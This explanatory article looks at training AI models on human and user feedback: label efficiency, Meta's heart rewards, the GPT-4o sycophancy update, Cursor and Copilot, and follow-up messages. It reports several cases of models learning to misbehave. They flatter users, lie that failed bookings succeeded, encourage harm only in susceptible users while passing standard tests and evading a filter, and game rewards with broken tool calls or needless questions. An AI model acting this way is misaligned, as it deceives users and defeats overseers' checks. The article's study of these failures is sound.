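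In one of the paper's examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. Having a labeller choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing about what they consider correct. The method instead paired "positive" with "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the ordinary one with 200,000. By extending fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project that the method with one million labels would match the ordinary one with a billion. Nobody has tested that projection.

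The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. Updating the model as labels arrived also helped a great deal, because later comparisons then came from a better model. With these updates, performance collapsed after a while unless the researchers added a small positive amount to each training signal.

Every label was still a choice between two answers, so the two-answer format can't have been the main bottleneck in the ordinary method. Most of that method's labels probably added little information because the model could already predict them, like the answers to single guesses at the four-digit code.

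The labels, though, were simulated by a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and the same model judged the results. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed, and had none of the errors people make when they get tired or overlook a number. The most informative pairs for a reward model may also be the slowest and hardest for people to judge. Choosing better pairs also can't recover information that the labeller misses or that comparisons don't record.

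### Useful information per hour

The time a person spends, the information in the answer and the training method all affect how much a developer gets from an hour of work:

$$\text{useful bits per hour}=\frac{3600}{t}\times I\times k$$

t is the number of seconds per judgement, including the time to read the output. I is the mutual information between the answer and whatever the model hasn't yet learned about the person's wishes, so mistakes and repetition both reduce it. The last factor, k, is the share of that information that the training method keeps. Better pairs raise I, and reducing a comment to "negative" lowers k.

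In two invented cases, a pharmacist can give a quick label alone or add a comment. All the inputs are illustrative.

The pharmacist takes 10 seconds to pick the better of two opening lines and is right 85% of the time, so each choice provides 0.39 bits of information. Adding a comment takes another 50 seconds and identifies one of four equally likely reasons for the choice, such as "warmer", which provides 2 bits. Only 1 of those 2 bits is left after training.

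**Checking doses.** The pharmacist spends 180 seconds checking a whole leaflet against the prescription. If the pharmacist makes no mistakes and rejects one leaflet in ten, each verdict carries 0.47 bits of information. After a rejection, writing a comment takes another 120 seconds and identifies one of 256 equally likely faults, which gives 8 bits. Training retains three quarters of those 8 bits.

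| Task | Feedback | Average time | Useful bits per judgement | Useful bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening lines | Choice only | 10 s | 0.39 | 140 |
| Opening lines | Choice and comment | 60 s | 1.39 | 83 |
| Checking doses | Verdict only | 180 s | 0.47 | 9 |
| Checking doses | Verdict, with a comment on each rejection | 192 s | 1.07 | 20 |

Fast choices alone have the higher yield for opening lines, but adding slow comments more than doubles the yield for doses. A comment is worth adding when it provides more useful bits per extra second than the label provides per second on its own. For opening lines, the comment provides 0.02 bits per extra second and the choice provides 0.039 bits per second. For doses, the comment provides 0.05 and the verdict only 0.0026, because the pharmacist spends most of the time checking the leaflet. When people have already spent minutes finding a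 fault, it makes sense to let them describe it.

The formula gives every bit equal value, which can mislead a developer choosing between tasks. An hour of comparing opening lines yields seven times as many useful bits as an hour of checking and commenting on doses, but none of them would help the assistant get a dose right.

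## What happens when a product learns from its users' clicks?

The users of a finished product give the company huge amounts of free feedback just by using it, whereas the company would have to pay pharmacists to judge leaflets. Users accept a suggestion, send a heart, or ask the same question again in different words. The company can train the model on these actions, but most users weren't trying to grade it.

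| What the user does | A possible reason | What training may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a heart | To say goodbye | The answer was good |
| Clicks thumbs up | The answer was reassuring | The answer was right |
| Accepts a code suggestion | Half of it is useful | The suggestion was correct |
| Ignores a code suggestion | To think for a moment | The suggestion was wrong |
| Asks again in other words | They changed their mind | The earlier answer was bad |

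A thumbs up can mean that the user liked the answer or that the answer was right, and both are recorded the same way. If an assistant wrongly tells a patient that 8 tablets a day is fine, the relieved patient may click thumbs up, just as a patient who had checked a correct dose would. More clicks won't separate the two cases, and the reassuring answer may even be more popular. A company can at least tell a paid annotator to check the dose before rating the answer.

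### A heart that meant goodbye

Meta tried this with its chatbot, whose users can add a heart to any reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

Users give a heart to about 1 reply in 1,000, so the presence or absence of a heart carries at most about 0.011 bits of information on average. In the training data, every reply without a heart was a negative example, including replies that satisfied people who never send hearts.

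The reward model still predicted behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users sent them. Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on this score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
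|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart to end a chat on a friendly note, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it turn after turn while the user was still typing, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

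The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows only that people sent more hearts. This is another case of over-optimisation, because training pushed for a higher score and unnecessary goodbyes were an easy way to get one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure the same spring. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

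The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so there is no basis for blaming the whole failure on the buttons.

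Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose a user announces a reckless plan, and an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Reward used in training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main signal, plus thumbs at half weight | 1.10 | 1.00 |
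| Main signal weakened to 70%, no thumbs | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Main signal weakened to 70%, plus thumbs at half weight | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Only the last combination favours flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
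| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well in them. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

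By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

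OpenAI didn't conclude that the clicks were worthless. It still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Learning which users to mislead

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied whether a model could learn to behave badly only with the people who would reward it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in repeated rounds. In each round it talked to users played by other language models, and training made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely.

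| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with faulty software | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had gone through |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good mood after making the harmful choice | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

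Users in the booking setting couldn't see the error, much like the person in Lang and colleagues' example, where an agent hides failed installations.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement. If 98 users in 100 want good advice and 2 want encouragement, a model earns 98 thumbs-up by giving everyone good advice and 2 by encouraging everyone. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can earn all 100 by giving each group what it wants.

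Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It recognised them from background details in the conversation, even when those details didn't openly suggest that the person was gullible. Someone checking 100 random conversations would find about two harmful ones. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

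Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Safety training.** They mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.
- **A filter.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model then learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter often missed this.

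The researchers designed the simulated users to give bad feedback and chose settings where they expected trouble. They describe the setting about risky choices as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harm, but not how many real users would reward it. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

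Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study of misled human judges to argue that real people can be exploited too, but part of that study later failed to replicate, which weakens this evidence. Meta's experiment with hearts involved real users, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These users may simply have enjoyed a warmer tone, so the increase isn't evidence of manipulation, but a company would have good reason to look for manipulation in those uses first.

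### Training on accepted code

Code editors collect a more useful kind of click. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion has to work with the result, so accepting a bad one soon causes them trouble.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on these decisions. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

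$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its confidence is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. During training, Cursor released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours so that it could train each update on users' reactions to the current model.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer useless ones to ignore. That is a real improvement, but mostly in when the model makes suggestions.

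A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. The software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes other edits first. It would therefore record a rejection when a programmer spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion, which would teach the model to prefer suggestions that people can judge quickly.

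GitHub ran into a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot, which it originally built to maximise acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this focus can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. On that measure its newer model did 20% better, while its acceptance rate rose by 12%. An early version of the new model had the opposite fault and padded its code with comments, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

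In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, and at least the second measure is close to what the training rewarded.

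Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- **Broken tool calls.** To read a file or run a command, the agent has to send a correctly formatted request called a tool call. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to send a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because that example would never count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.
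- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a good edit and −1 for a bad one. On a task where it succeeds 30% of the time, trying earns −0.4 on average, so any response that earns 0 scores better. The suggestion model also earns 0 for doing nothing, but that is useful because the programmer can keep typing, whereas a user who asked an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent makes no edit.

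Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because users are trying to get something done and will complain. That probably holds for code that breaks within the hour, but it is less likely to hold for security holes that nobody notices for months. It didn't hold for GPT-4o's trial users, who liked the faulty model.

### What users type next

In a chat, users can explain in their next message what a click leaves out. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in more than a million public ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were new attempts at a request that included some feedback, such as "could you provide more details?". Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise. Without any button, users sent about 21 messages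 with corrections or clarifications for every one with praise.

Follow-up messages are hard to interpret. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been good. A model trained to treat the second message as a correction could start leaving cheese out of pasta recipes even for people who didn't ask for vegan ones.

Early attempts to train on follow-ups had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected requests where the user had been dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, either from the request alone or with the user's complaint as well. They then trained smaller models to imitate the answers. These are the results for Mistral 7B, using one set of conversations:

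| Answers used for training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint as well | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the easier test but made them much worse on the harder one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that learning to guess at unstated wishes makes a model worse at following such requests.

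Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges fail to see the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing condition in a database command. Two models then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error:

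| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a mistake | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the mistake is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This experiment comes close to directly comparing a rejection, a critique and a correction in words. Each increase in detail helped, and the weaker model gained much more. But the feedback was always accurate, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback. The experiment also tested revision, not training.

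They then looked at the cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only with feedback. When a stronger model compared the two revisions, it chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Judges tended to miss the same errors that the revising model had missed and to reward improvements in style. With complaints from real conversations, the judge chose the revision that addressed the complaint only 34% of the time. That figure is less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision addressed a real complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators.

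This criticism could explain some of the disappointing results, since Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, but it doesn't show that the models they trained were better. To find out, someone would need to train a model on complaints and have experts in the relevant subjects check its answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people had great difficulty making such comparisons because the answers were long and covered many subjects.

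Filtering the training examples for quality seems to help. Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers in response to users' follow-ups, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. The model's score in a test based on real users' requests rose by 2.5 points without a quality filter, and by 23.4 when reward models removed poor examples. But much of that gain didn't come from the feedback. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons with the original ChatGPT answers. Training on fresh answers, written without seeing the follow-ups, raised that to 46.3%, while training on the user-guided rewrites instead raised it to 52.0%.

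In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) have the model re-read its first answer with the user's next message as the feedback, and skip the rewriting. If the user writes "rewrite this in a formal tone", the model becomes less likely to begin a similar email with "Hey". If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities of the words in the email barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

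They trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations, and compared a set chosen for containing feedback with a random one:

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

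The improvements were modest, but they required no labels, and even random conversations did little damage. The method adapted to one person much faster. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model's answers beat its original ones more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed, the model adapted to the new preference.

That flexibility also makes it easier to teach a model bad behaviour, because a written message can carry more information than a thumbs-up about what a malicious user wants. Liu and colleagues found that some users praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

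### Telling a feed what you don't want

Social media and video sites learned from clicks long before chatbots did. They also offer buttons for correcting their recommendations, and a person who presses one can reasonably expect the feed to change.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study, used data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's controls reduce unwanted recommendations. The controls included a dislike button, an option to stop recommendations from a channel, and a way to remove videos from the viewing history. At best, they cut unwanted recommendations by almost half, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, and at worst they had the opposite effect.

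Disliking a video about a crash diet, like rejecting a leaflet, doesn't show what the user objected to. A written instruction such as "no crash diets, but keep the recipes" would make that clear.

Written instructions wouldn't guarantee a better feed, because recommendation systems also learn from what people click on and watch. If someone asks not to see crash-diet videos but still opens every one, the company has to decide which signal to follow. A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to follow the clicks. Researchers could test whether written instructions help by repeating Mozilla's test with them and counting the unwanted videos that still appear.
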